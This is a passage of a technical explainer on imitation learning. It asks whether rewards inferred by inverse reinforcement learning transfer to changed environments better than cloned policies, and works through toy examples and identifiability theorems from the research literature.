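# Inferring Rewards or Copying Policies: Which Carries Over When the Environment Changes

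## Rewards, policies and the argument that rewards carry over

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from examples of someone else performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, most drivers can merge safely onto a busy motorway, but hardly any could say how many seconds of delay an extra metre of clearance is worth. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two main strategies. The machine can learn to reproduce the demonstrator's actions, or it can infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and work out its own way to achieve it.

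When the machine works under the same conditions as the demonstrator, copying is usually simpler and often good enough. The difference matters when conditions change, such as when a door that used to open stays shut or the learner has wheels where the demonstrator had legs. The researchers who founded reward inference expected inferred goals to carry over to new conditions better than copied actions. Their argument depends on several conditions that can fail.

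### States, rewards and policies

Most of this research describes the learner's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that makes one choice after another. For example, a robot might be standing in front of a door. It can go through the door in one step and reach a charging point in a second, or it can take a corridor that reaches the charging point in four steps. The robot receives a reward of 10 for arriving and loses 1 for every step. A run ends when it arrives or after 20 steps.

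The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next; here it is the square the robot occupies. An *action* is a move it can make from there. The *dynamics*, written $p(s'|s,a)$, are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. With the door unlocked, pushing at it leads to the far side with probability 1. A *reward function*, $r(s,a)$, scores states or actions, and the agent tries to maximize its long-run total score. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. The robot's runs are short, so the totals below use $\gamma = 1$ and are plain sums.

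A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. Its value from a state $s$ is the total the agent can expect by following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The best policy chooses, in each state,

$$\pi^{*}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big]$$

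where $V^{*}$ is the value of acting optimally from then on. In words: take the action whose immediate reward, plus the average worth of the places it may lead to, comes out highest. Computing this policy from a known reward and known dynamics is *planning*. Reinforcement learning looks for the same policy by trial and error.

*Behavioral cloning* treats imitation as supervised learning. An engineer collects pairs of states and demonstrated actions, then trains a model with parameters $\theta$, such as a neural network, to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, for instance by minimizing the sum of $-\log \pi_{\theta}(a|s)$ over the pairs. This requires neither a reward nor knowledge of the dynamics.

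*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) searches for a reward function that explains the same demonstrations. In its classical form, it also uses a model of the dynamics. Most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and computing a policy that does well under it, until the policy's behavior resembles the demonstrations. To keep the search manageable, researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, so that only the weights $w$ need to be found. For a car, the features might be speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and time lost.

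### Four kinds of change

The *source environment* is where the demonstrator acted, and the *target environment* is where the learner has to act. A method transfers better the more of the demonstrator's true reward the learner collects in the target environment. How well it transfers depends heavily on what has changed between the two environments.

The dynamics can change while everything else stays the same. For example, someone might lock the door, or wet the floor so that the robot's wheels slip. The same actions then lead to different places, but the robot should still end up at the charging point.

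The starting state or the layout can change, as when the robot begins in the corridor or in a building with another floor plan. Cloning can run into a milder version of this problem even in the same building. A small error takes the learner slightly off the demonstrator's path, to a state with fewer examples, where another error is more likely. Gammelli and colleagues treat this mismatch between training and deployment data, known as covariate shift, as one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. One remedy is the DAgger algorithm, in which the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. Because DAgger can correct such failures without a reward, they don't prove that the learner needed one.

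A new task changes the reward itself. If the robot must now fetch a parcel, an inferred reward for reaching the charging point is the wrong reward, even if it was accurate for the old task. Parts of it may still be useful, such as the penalty for wasted steps.

Finally, the body can change. Roboticists call a body, with its sensors, joints and possible movements, an *embodiment*. A person's wrist movements may have no counterpart in a two-fingered gripper, and a wide robot may not fit through a door that a narrow one used. A reward that scores the state of the world, such as whether the parcel is on the table, can still apply to the new body, but one that scores particular joint movements probably cannot.

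Real cases combine these. A robot arm in an unfamiliar kitchen faces a new layout and, since the drawers stick, new dynamics as well.

### The argument of Russell and Ng

Stuart Russell introduced IRL in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) credit him with the claim that a reward is inherently more transferable than a policy. They reason that if a robot's movements become slightly noisier, its learned policy will probably become unusable because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward needs no revision, since noise in the wheels doesn't change where the robot should go. If the target environment has states that the source environment lacked, the learner can extend the reward to cover them but might have to discard the policy.

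The best-known wording of this argument comes from *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which calls the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces the sentence. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with methods from economics, quotes Ng and Russell's related remark that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior".

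The claim that rewards are succinct is the easiest of these to accept. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. The cloned policy consists of turns at particular intersections, so it provides no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. A preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can be written with two weights and applies to any street with a speed limit.

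The formula for the best policy gives a better reason than brevity to expect rewards to transfer, because it combines the reward with the dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing* (2022) describes a policy as a mixture of the two and recommends separating the goal from the dynamics to help transfer. A cloned policy solves the planning problem for the old dynamics, but a learner that has the reward can put the new $p(s'|s,a)$ into the formula and solve the problem again.

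Ng and Russell used this reason to expect transfer as motivation. They characterized the rewards that fit a given policy, derived three algorithms for choosing one, and tried these on small problems, but they did not move a recovered reward into an altered environment. In the lecture slides *CSC2626 Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Casas writes that IRL *assumes* that the reward is the most concise and transferable definition of the task, and calling this an assumption is about right. The slides list Ng and Russell as background, alongside Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004).

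Abbeel and Ng's own guarantee is about something else. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features. Then the value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, then for any weight vector of length at most 1,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert \;\le\; \epsilon$$

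where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The learner therefore does almost as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, even though, as Abbeel and Ng point out, it may never recover the demonstrator's reward. But the feature totals depend on the dynamics, and both sets of totals here belong to the source environment. A learner can meet this guarantee in full and hold a reward that would lead it badly astray anywhere else.

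The claim has nevertheless persisted in the literature. Arora and Doshi repeat that a learned reward remains a useful basis when the new conditions "differ mildly", though later citations tend to omit this qualification. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) still presents a learned reward as a basis for evaluating changes to the environment.

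### The locked door

In the robot example, the demonstrator goes through the door every time, reaches the charging point in two steps and collects 10 − 2 = 8. This is optimal, since the corridor would have given 10 − 4 = 6. For the starting square, a policy cloned from these runs learns only to push at the door.

Now someone locks the door. The clone pushes, stays where it is, and pushes again, because it applies the same rule to the same state. After 20 steps its total reward is −20. A learner that knows the true reward and the lock makes a new plan, takes the corridor and collects 6. The 26-point difference comes entirely from the change in dynamics, since both learners collect 8 when the door is open.

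So far the learner has been given the true reward. In practice it would have to infer one, and other rewards also fit these demonstrations. Consider a reward for standing at the door, which gives 1 for each step the robot begins in front of the door, −2 for each step it begins anywhere else, and nothing for the charging point. As long as the door opens, the robot cannot stay in front of it, because every move takes it to another square. The demonstrated route scores 1 − 2 = −1 under this reward. The corridor scores 1 − 6 = −5, and each trip away from the door and back loses another point. The best policy is therefore to go straight through the door, as the demonstrator did.

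When the door is locked, pushing it leaves the robot in front of it, and the robot receives a reward of 1 again. Twenty pushes score 20 while the corridor still scores −5, so a perfect planner now keeps the robot at the door for the whole run.

| What the learner uses | True reward, door open | True reward, door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 8 | −20 |
| Planning with the true reward | 8 | 6 |
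| Planning with the door reward | 8 | −20 |

More demonstrations with the door open would not help, because both rewards predict the same behavior there. A preference for short descriptions would not help either, because the door reward and the true reward each take two numbers to write down. Even in a building this small, a reward can be succinct without being transferable, although Ng and Russell named the two properties together.

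### What the argument takes for granted

The planner's 6 points depend on four assumptions: the demonstrator's reward stays the same when the environment changes, the learner can recover that reward, the learner can plan in the new environment, and the demonstrator was close to optimal in the old one.

In the door example, the learner fails to recover the right reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from Ng and Russell's argument and raise the same problem. Since many rewards can explain the same optimal policy, it is unclear whether the one a learner settles on will carry over to new dynamics. Unvisited states make the problem worse. If the corridor had a pale carpet that the demonstrator would never let a muddy robot cross, runs through the door would not reveal that preference.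 Arora and Doshi suggest that the learner extend the reward to new states, but this works only if the features that matter there also varied in the old ones.

Whether the reward stays fixed depends partly on how it was written. "Reach the charging point" and "reach it through the door" look like the same goal while the door is unlocked, but only the first can still be achieved once it is locked. People also change their minds when circumstances change. A demonstrator who wanted the robot to charge when that took only two steps might prefer that it wait for someone with a key if the alternative is a long detour. A reward that accurately recorded the demonstrator's old preferences would then no longer match the current ones.

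Planning requires information about the target environment. A planner whose model still has the door opening will push at it just as the clone does. If it corrects the model after one failed push and takes the corridor, it ends with 10 − 5 = 5, one point less than if the model had been correct from the start. Part of the advantage of rewards in the example therefore comes from information, because the planner finds out that the door is locked and the clone cannot use that information. An experiment that lets one method practise in the target environment and freezes the other measures the combined effect of using rewards and having this extra information.

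For some problems, information about the dynamics is easy to get. On a road network, the map supplies most of it. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published real-world use of IRL, in which researchers working on Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. This shows that inference and planning can work at that scale, but it doesn't by itself show how much of the improvement came from inferring a reward rather than from having data on 110 million trips.

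Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. The first sentence of their abstract defines the problem as extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". Suppose the demonstrator always took the corridor because they never noticed that the door opens. A learner that assumes optimality must conclude that the door carries a penalty of at least 2, enough to cancel its advantage. The learner will then apply this mistaken penalty to doors in other buildings.

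Later methods loosen the assumption, many by supposing that the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected after taking the action and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The more reward a mistake loses, the less likely it is. With $\sigma$ equal to 1 and only the two routes to choose from, the demonstrator would take the corridor, worth 6 rather than 8, about 12 percent of the time. An occasional detour therefore no longer implies that the demonstrator hates doors. Taking the detour every time still implies it, because the model allows for random slips but not for a consistent mistake.

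### The case for copying

The clone in the example had a deprived education. It saw one door, always open. Nothing in the definition of a policy prevents it from responding to a lock, provided that the state includes the lock and the training data include some locked doors. Demonstrations from both kinds of day would teach it to go through when the door is open and round when it is not, for totals of 8 and 6, the same as the planner's. Suppose the lock is invisible. A policy that takes its recent history as input could learn from a demonstrator who tried the door once and then turned away, and it would collect 5, which is what the planner gets when it too has to discover the lock by pushing. (The same demonstrations would have exposed the door reward as false, so varied data help both learners.)

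Gammelli and colleagues describe one way to build in this flexibility. The engineer trains a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s,\omega)$ that takes a desired outcome $\omega$ as input along with the state. Each recorded run is an example of how to reach the outcome it ended in, so even a failed attempt at one goal is a valid demonstration of another. At deployment, the user supplies a new goal. They expect such a policy to generalize better to new tasks and unseen goals than one that imitates the pursuit of a single reward. This is relevant when the task changes, which is when an inferred reward is weakest.

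Economists have had the same dispute for half a century. A reduced-form model, as they call it, summarizes how people behave, much as a cloned policy does, while a structural model recovers the preferences behind the behavior. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that structural models are better for predicting how people will respond when a government changes the rules. Rawat and Rust agree, but concede that a reduced-form model can make some of these predictions too, if the rules have varied enough in the past for the model to take them as an input.

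Their example of a case without such variation is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Past behavior therefore offered little evidence of how Danes would respond to a low rate. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what car owners want and computed what they would do under other taxes. In that simulation, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. The forecast depends on the estimated preferences being right, so it illustrates the use of a recovered reward but does not test whether one transfers. The condition about past variation is the more useful lesson for robots. A copied policy can adapt to changes that resemble differences within its training data, but only experiments can show how close the resemblance must be.

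Copying also avoids planning, which often takes the most computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the computation for one sweep of a basic planning algorithm is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds; at ten values each, that makes $10^{14}$ states. Neural networks that approximate the value function make some of these problems solvable, but they need a simulator or a great deal of practice. Early practice goes badly, which hardly matters in a simulator but can do serious harm with people in the room. A trained policy has to be evaluated only once per step, and it can act in the target environment immediately.

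## Proofs about when an inferred reward carries over

In small problems, researchers can describe every reward that explains a given policy. There are infinitely many, and they can make different actions optimal as soon as the dynamics change. The door reward in the robot example looks contrived, but it illustrates this problem. Proofs that an inferred reward transfers therefore need additional assumptions or data.

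### Every reward that fits

The *feasible set* contains all the reward functions that explain the same demonstrations equally well. If the demonstrator acts optimally, a reward belongs to the set exactly when it has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - c(s,a)$$

Here $V$ can be any list of numbers, one for each state. The term $c(s,a)$ is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give this formula and note that $V$ is the value function for the reward, while $c$ is how much the demonstrator would lose by choosing that action. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give the counterpart for tasks with a fixed number of steps.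 They also point out that every feasible set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any demonstrator because it makes all policies optimal.

Demonstrators who sometimes slip give more away. If someone takes action L 73 percent of the time and action R 27 percent, the noise model from the previous section, with $\sigma = 1$, implies that L is worth 1 more than R. Had they always taken L, the gap could have been any size. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what stays hidden even from an observer who knows all these probabilities exactly. Their demonstrator receives a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, an assumption called entropy regularization, which leads to the same exponential rule. For every function $v$ on the states, exactly one reward fits:

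$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free. The observer learns how the actions in a state compare, but not how much of an action's value comes immediately and how much comes later.

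### Potential shaping

Any two rewards that fit such a demonstrator differ by *potential shaping*:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it when it leaves, so over a long run these terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s)$ for the state $s$ where the agent started. This changes the value of every action available in $s$ by the same amount, so the ranking of those actions stays the same.

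A case with three states shows both the cancellation and how it fails. In state A, action L gives a reward of 1 and leads to X, while action R gives 0 and leads to Y. X and Y are absorbing (the agent can never leave them) and give a reward of 0. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(X) = -10$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere. The shaped reward for L is then $1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8$, and the reward for R is still 0. Each step in X now gives $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$, for a discounted total of 10. L therefore has a value of $-8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 1$ and R has a value of 0, exactly as under the true reward.

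Now swap the destinations, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X.

| | Value of L | Value of R | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, original destinations | 1 | 0 | L |
| Shaped reward, original destinations | 1 | 0 | L |
| True reward, swapped destinations | 1 | 0 | L |
| Shaped reward, swapped destinations | −8 | 9 | R |

The learner's table still penalizes L for leading to X, although it no longer does, and taking R now gives the rewards in X without the penalty. If the learner had instead attached the penalty to arriving in X, it would have applied to R and again cancelled those rewards. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result that shaping in this next-state form preserves the best policies under all dynamics. The error arises because the learner averages the penalty over the old destinations and stores the result as a property of the action.

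### Rewards that depend only on the state

In state A, the shaping changed the reward for L by −9 and the reward for R by 0. A *state-only reward* cannot change this way, because it is the same for every action in a given state. Shaping can therefore keep a reward state-only only if the potential's expected value at the next step is the same for every action. If the actions have sufficiently different effects, only a constant potential meets this condition, and it adds the same amount to the reward everywhere. One environment can then be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows the demonstrator's choice probabilities.

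Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), studied state-only rewards and proved that two of them lead to the same best policies in all tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. Their demonstrator acts optimally and so never reveals the size of a preference. One task is therefore never enough to identify the reward. (The door reward depended only on the robot's square, and it fitted an optimal demonstrator perfectly.)

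Several well-chosen tasks are enough. Suppose the person's reward for each state lies between −1 and 1, and that in every state they can either stay or move to a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and watches what the person does. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state must be worth at least 0.5 to them. Each demonstration halves the remaining range, so ten demonstrations narrow it from 2 to about 0.002. The learner can test all the states at once. Varying the dynamics instead of the bonus also works.

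Amin and colleagues also considered a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It acts on its best current guess, and the person demonstrates the right behavior only when the learner's policy falls short by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Each such mistake rules out a portion of the remaining rewards, so the total number of mistakes cannot exceed

$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of states minus one. With six states and a tolerance of 0.1, that comes to about 270 mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. The learner may never identify the reward, and nothing in the proof prevents it from making a serious mistake late on. The guarantee also requires a person who keeps checking.

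### Two demonstrators in different environments

A learner can instead keep rewards that depend on actions and watch two demonstrators who have the same reward but act under different dynamics. The learner can usually detect potential shaping in one environment that it can't detect in the other. In the three-state case, a demonstrator in the swapped environment would still choose L, which rules out the shaped reward.

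Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two sufficiently different discount factors in a suitable environment, determine the reward up to a constant. Their condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Write $P^i_a$ for the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator takes action $a$ in environment $i$. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

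$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}|-1$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and the rank counts the independent columns. The left-hand columns generate all the shaping that the first demonstrator cannot reveal, and the right-hand columns do the same for the second. Constants always appear in both, so $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$ is the highest rank possible.

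The three-state case fails this test even with both demonstrators, since the rank is 4 and the condition requires 5. Neither person could choose whether to stay in A, so we can't infer the value of being there from their choices. A reward that adds 10 to both actions in A fits both people. In a third environment where R leaves the agent in A, this reward makes it best to choose R forever, for a supposed value of 100, although the true value is 0 and L would have given 1. But if A's actions still lead only to X or Y, with any probabilities, the extra 10 doesn't change which policy is best. Rolland and colleagues proved more generally that a reward that fits two demonstrators can give the best policy in a particular third environment even when the demonstrators don't fully determine the reward. This theorem is the more useful one when we know which environment the learner will be in.

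No number of demonstrators is enough to fully identify the reward if the state includes something that changes on its own and that nobody can influence, such as the weather. People's choices cannot show how much they like rain if none of their actions affect whether it rains. Rolland and colleagues call something like the weather an exogenous variable and note that such variables are common in economics and finance. The missing information matters only if the learner enters an environment where it can control the variable.

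### When the policies are only approximately known

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly, which would take infinitely many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly the condition can mislead, using a problem with two states, 0 and 1, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. The demonstrators want to be in state 1, which gives a reward of 1 per step. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero.

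Suppose the learner nevertheless settles on the negation of the true reward. In the environment where actions have no effect, a noisy demonstrator chooses at random under either reward, so the negated reward fits perfectly. In the other environment, the error shrinks with $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, a demonstrator who wants to reach state 1 takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8 percent of the time, and one who wants to avoid it does so about 50.2 percent of the time. An observer would need to see that choice roughly 200,000 times to tell the two apart with confidence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then move the learner to an environment where action 1 keeps it in state 1 and action 0 takes it out. The negated reward favors leaving the only state that yields true reward, and the resulting policy loses about 4.81. Both rewards are state-only, so restricting the learner to state-only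 rewards would not have prevented this loss.

Their remedy is to measure how different the two environments are. The shaping that one environment hides forms a flat space, like a plane through the origin, and the other environment has a plane of its own. If the planes nearly coincide, a large error in the reward can lie close to both. *Principal angles* measure the tilt between them, one direction at a time. The first angle is always zero because both planes contain the constants, so the guarantee depends on the second, $\theta_2$. If each demonstrator comes within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then planning with that reward under any dynamics on the same states and actions loses at most

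$$\varepsilon = \frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $C$ depends on the problem. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound.

The constant can be very large. For the usual entropy bonus, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula for it includes the factor $\exp(2R/(\sigma(1-\gamma)))$, where $R$ is the largest reward. With $R = \sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor alone is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. They acknowledge that the bound covers the worst case and may be far from tight. The angle is still a useful guide to which demonstrations to collect. In their simulations, two demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a wind blowing north and the other in a wind blowing east. The learner then faced either a south wind or no wind and rearranged controls. The stronger the wind during the demonstrations, the larger the second angle and the better the learned reward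 transferred.

They also show that with a single demonstrator, exact transfer to all the dynamics in even a tiny neighborhood of the original is impossible unless the learner narrows the class of rewards. An approximate guarantee is still possible, and its bound is the larger of two terms, one proportional to $\hat\varepsilon$ and the other to $D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the source and target dynamics and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner will consider. Small changes in the transition probabilities produce small angles and so add little loss. Zhao and colleagues likewise prove that rewards transfer between sufficiently similar environments when the task has a fixed number of steps. These results support Arora and Doshi's version of the claim, in which the new conditions differ only mildly.

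### No guarantee for any change

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) seems to prove the opposite. By Theorem 52, if a learner knows one demonstrator's complete policy and the dynamics then change at all, even in a single state, the reward it infers may no longer have the same best policies as the true one. Theorem 53 adds that the feasible set always contains two rewards that are as far apart under the new dynamics as a reward and its negation. Theorems 54 and 55 prove the same for any change in the discount factor, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. The results cover both optimal demonstrators and the standard models of noisy ones.

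For example, suppose an action leads to two places with equal probability, and the reward includes a bonus of 100 for landing in one and −100 for landing in the other. The bonus averages to zero, so no demonstrator's choices can reveal it. If the odds become 51 to 49, it adds $0.51 \times 100 - 0.49 \times 100 = 2$ to the value of the action, which is enough to outweigh a true preference of 1 for something else. Even a much smaller change in the odds can have this effect if the bonus is larger. With bonuses of plus and minus a million, a shift of one in 100,000 adds 20.

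Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a robot that tries to move right lands directly to the right or on either of the two adjacent diagonals, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each landing, while another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. Once the floor is dry and the robot always lands where it aims, the first reward gives 1 for moving right and the second gives −1.

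The discount result relies on shifting reward between time steps. For example, a reward can be changed by adding 900 for moving from one state to another and subtracting 1,000 for the next step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the changes cancel, because the later 1,000 is discounted to 900. At $\gamma = 0.89$ it is discounted to 890, so taking the two steps earns 10 extra points that were not in the demonstrator's reward.

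### How the theorems fit together

The results do not contradict one another, because they allow different rewards and suppose different data.

| Result | The reward may depend on | Size of reward | Demonstrations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | State | Bounded | Optimal behavior in chosen tasks | Near-optimal in any task |
| Cao and colleagues, Rolland and colleagues | State and action | Unbounded | Two exact policies that meet the rank condition | Optimal under any dynamics |
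| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | State and action | Bounded | Two demonstrators, approximately fitted | Limited loss under any dynamics |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | State and action | Bounded | One demonstrator, approximately fitted | Limited loss after small changes |
| Skalse and Abate | State, action and next state | Unbounded | One exact policy | None after any change |

If the reward cannot depend on the next state, the bonus of plus and minus 100 averages to zero and disappears. Skalse and Abate observe that this leaves potential shaping of the kind in the three-state case. That shaping still rules out exact transfer from one demonstrator, but whether a small change does much damage now depends on how large the potential can be.

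Suppose L leads to X 99 percent of the time instead of always, and to Y otherwise. With $\Phi(X) = -10$, the shaped value of L falls from 1 to 0.91, so the learner still chooses correctly. With $\Phi(X) = -1{,}000$, it falls to −8 and the learner switches to R. A limit on the size of rewards rules out the larger potential, which lets Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give some guarantee after a small change. The two papers also use different measures. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the overall scale of a reward, so a disagreement counts the same whether the rewards at stake are small or large, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the reward lost.

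Skalse and Abate stress that their analysis covers the worst case, and few people have a hidden million-point preference between two equally likely outcomes. They suggest that a learner that favors simple or sparse rewards might do better if people's real rewards are usually simple or sparse. This is plausible, but simplicity did not distinguish the door reward from the true one.

### Averaging over the feasible set

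A learner with only one set of demonstrations must still choose a policy, even though several rewards may fit them. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they handle this ambiguity. Some pick any reward that fits and accept the risk that it is wrong. Others choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimize the average loss over the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. Because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, the policy that does best on average is the best policy for the average reward.

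The average depends on which part of the set the learner uses. Lazzati and Metelli prove that limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 can favor some demonstrated policies over others before any data arrive. They instead bound the values and the losses from deviating, in a way that gives every policy the same weight. For an optimal demonstrator, the average is then 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for any other action there. For the entropy-regularized demonstrator, it is $\log\pi(a|s)$ after rescaling.

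Planning with this reward largely reproduces the demonstrated behavior. In the three-state case with a noisy demonstrator, $\log\pi$ still gives L the highest reward after the swap, which is correct because the true reward there was for the action itself. For the robot at the locked door, the average reward is 1 for every push, so the best plan is to push 20 times, which matches the cloned policy and also scores −20. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the demonstrator moved right across a 10-by-10 grid and then stopped, and the target grid reversed the arrow controls. Their planner chose much the same actions as a policy built to match the demonstrator's states and actions as closely as possible.

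Lazzati and Metelli mention that earlier work on adversarial IRL found this kind of reward unreliable in new environments. Their derivation gives a reason to use it anyway, since it minimizes the average loss for a learner with no other information. But the derivation also weakens the case for inferring rewards in that situation, because a learner that treats all the feasible rewards evenly ends up close to copying. Any large advantage over copying has to come from more varied demonstrations or from assumptions about what people are likely to want.

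### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) takes such an assumption as given. It fixes the average reward of a chosen "anchor" policy in every state, for example by assuming that doing nothing always gives zero reward. This leaves a single reward for each demonstrated policy. In the three-state case, assuming that R gives a reward of 0 everywhere selects the true reward, while assuming that it gives 1 in X and 0 elsewhere selects the shaped one. The demonstrations fit both assumptions equally well.

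The remaining problem is statistical. The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the source data and then plan in the target environment as if the estimate were exact, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments jointly. The combined equations contain a correction that cancels, to a first approximation, the effect of an imperfect fit in the source, but errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

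They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. They created a target environment by changing the clinical dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of noise in the policy, and used no treatment as the anchor. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the least noisy target policy, joint estimation cut the mean squared error in the states' estimated values by 92 percent, from 83.38 to 6.74. Regret, the shortfall of the resulting policy, fell by less than 2 percent, from 0.171 to 0.168, presumably because the two-step method already ranked most of the treatments that mattered correctly. Both methods plan with an inferred reward, so the experiment does not test how a copied policy would have done.

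### Limits of small finite models

Nearly all these theorems concern problems with a finite list of states and actions, and they assume that the source and target share the same list. Locking a door leaves the list unchanged, but adding a joint to a robot or new rooms to a building does not. Someone must then decide which new states correspond to which old ones before the reward can be applied, and a mistake in that matching can keep even a perfectly identified reward from carrying over.

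The theorems also treat rewards as tables, with a separate number for each entry. A neural network computes those numbers from shared weights, and its training favors some feasible rewards over others. This might steer it away from strange bonuses, or towards an accidental feature of the source environment, such as the door. Knowing which rewards are feasible isn't enough to predict which one the network will find. The results also mostly assume that the planner finds the best policy for that reward, which an approximate planner may not do.

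The proofs assume the demonstrator follows a known rule for turning rewards into actions. Real people may not, like the person who never noticed that the door opens. The guarantees also bound the loss from planning with an inferred reward, but not the loss of a policy cloned from the same two demonstrators with the dynamics as an extra input.

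## Simulations that change the dynamics after learning

Simulations can be used to compare the two methods after the dynamics change, a comparison the theorems leave out. The experimenter chooses a true reward, computes a demonstrator from it, and gives the demonstrations to two learners, one that clones the policy and one that infers the reward. The experimenter then changes the dynamics and scores both learners by the true reward, which neither has seen. Learners that infer the reward have scored higher in many of these experiments, but not all. The outcome depends on the kind of reward the demonstrator has and, even more, on whether the demonstrations came from one environment or several.

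### A hundred random problems

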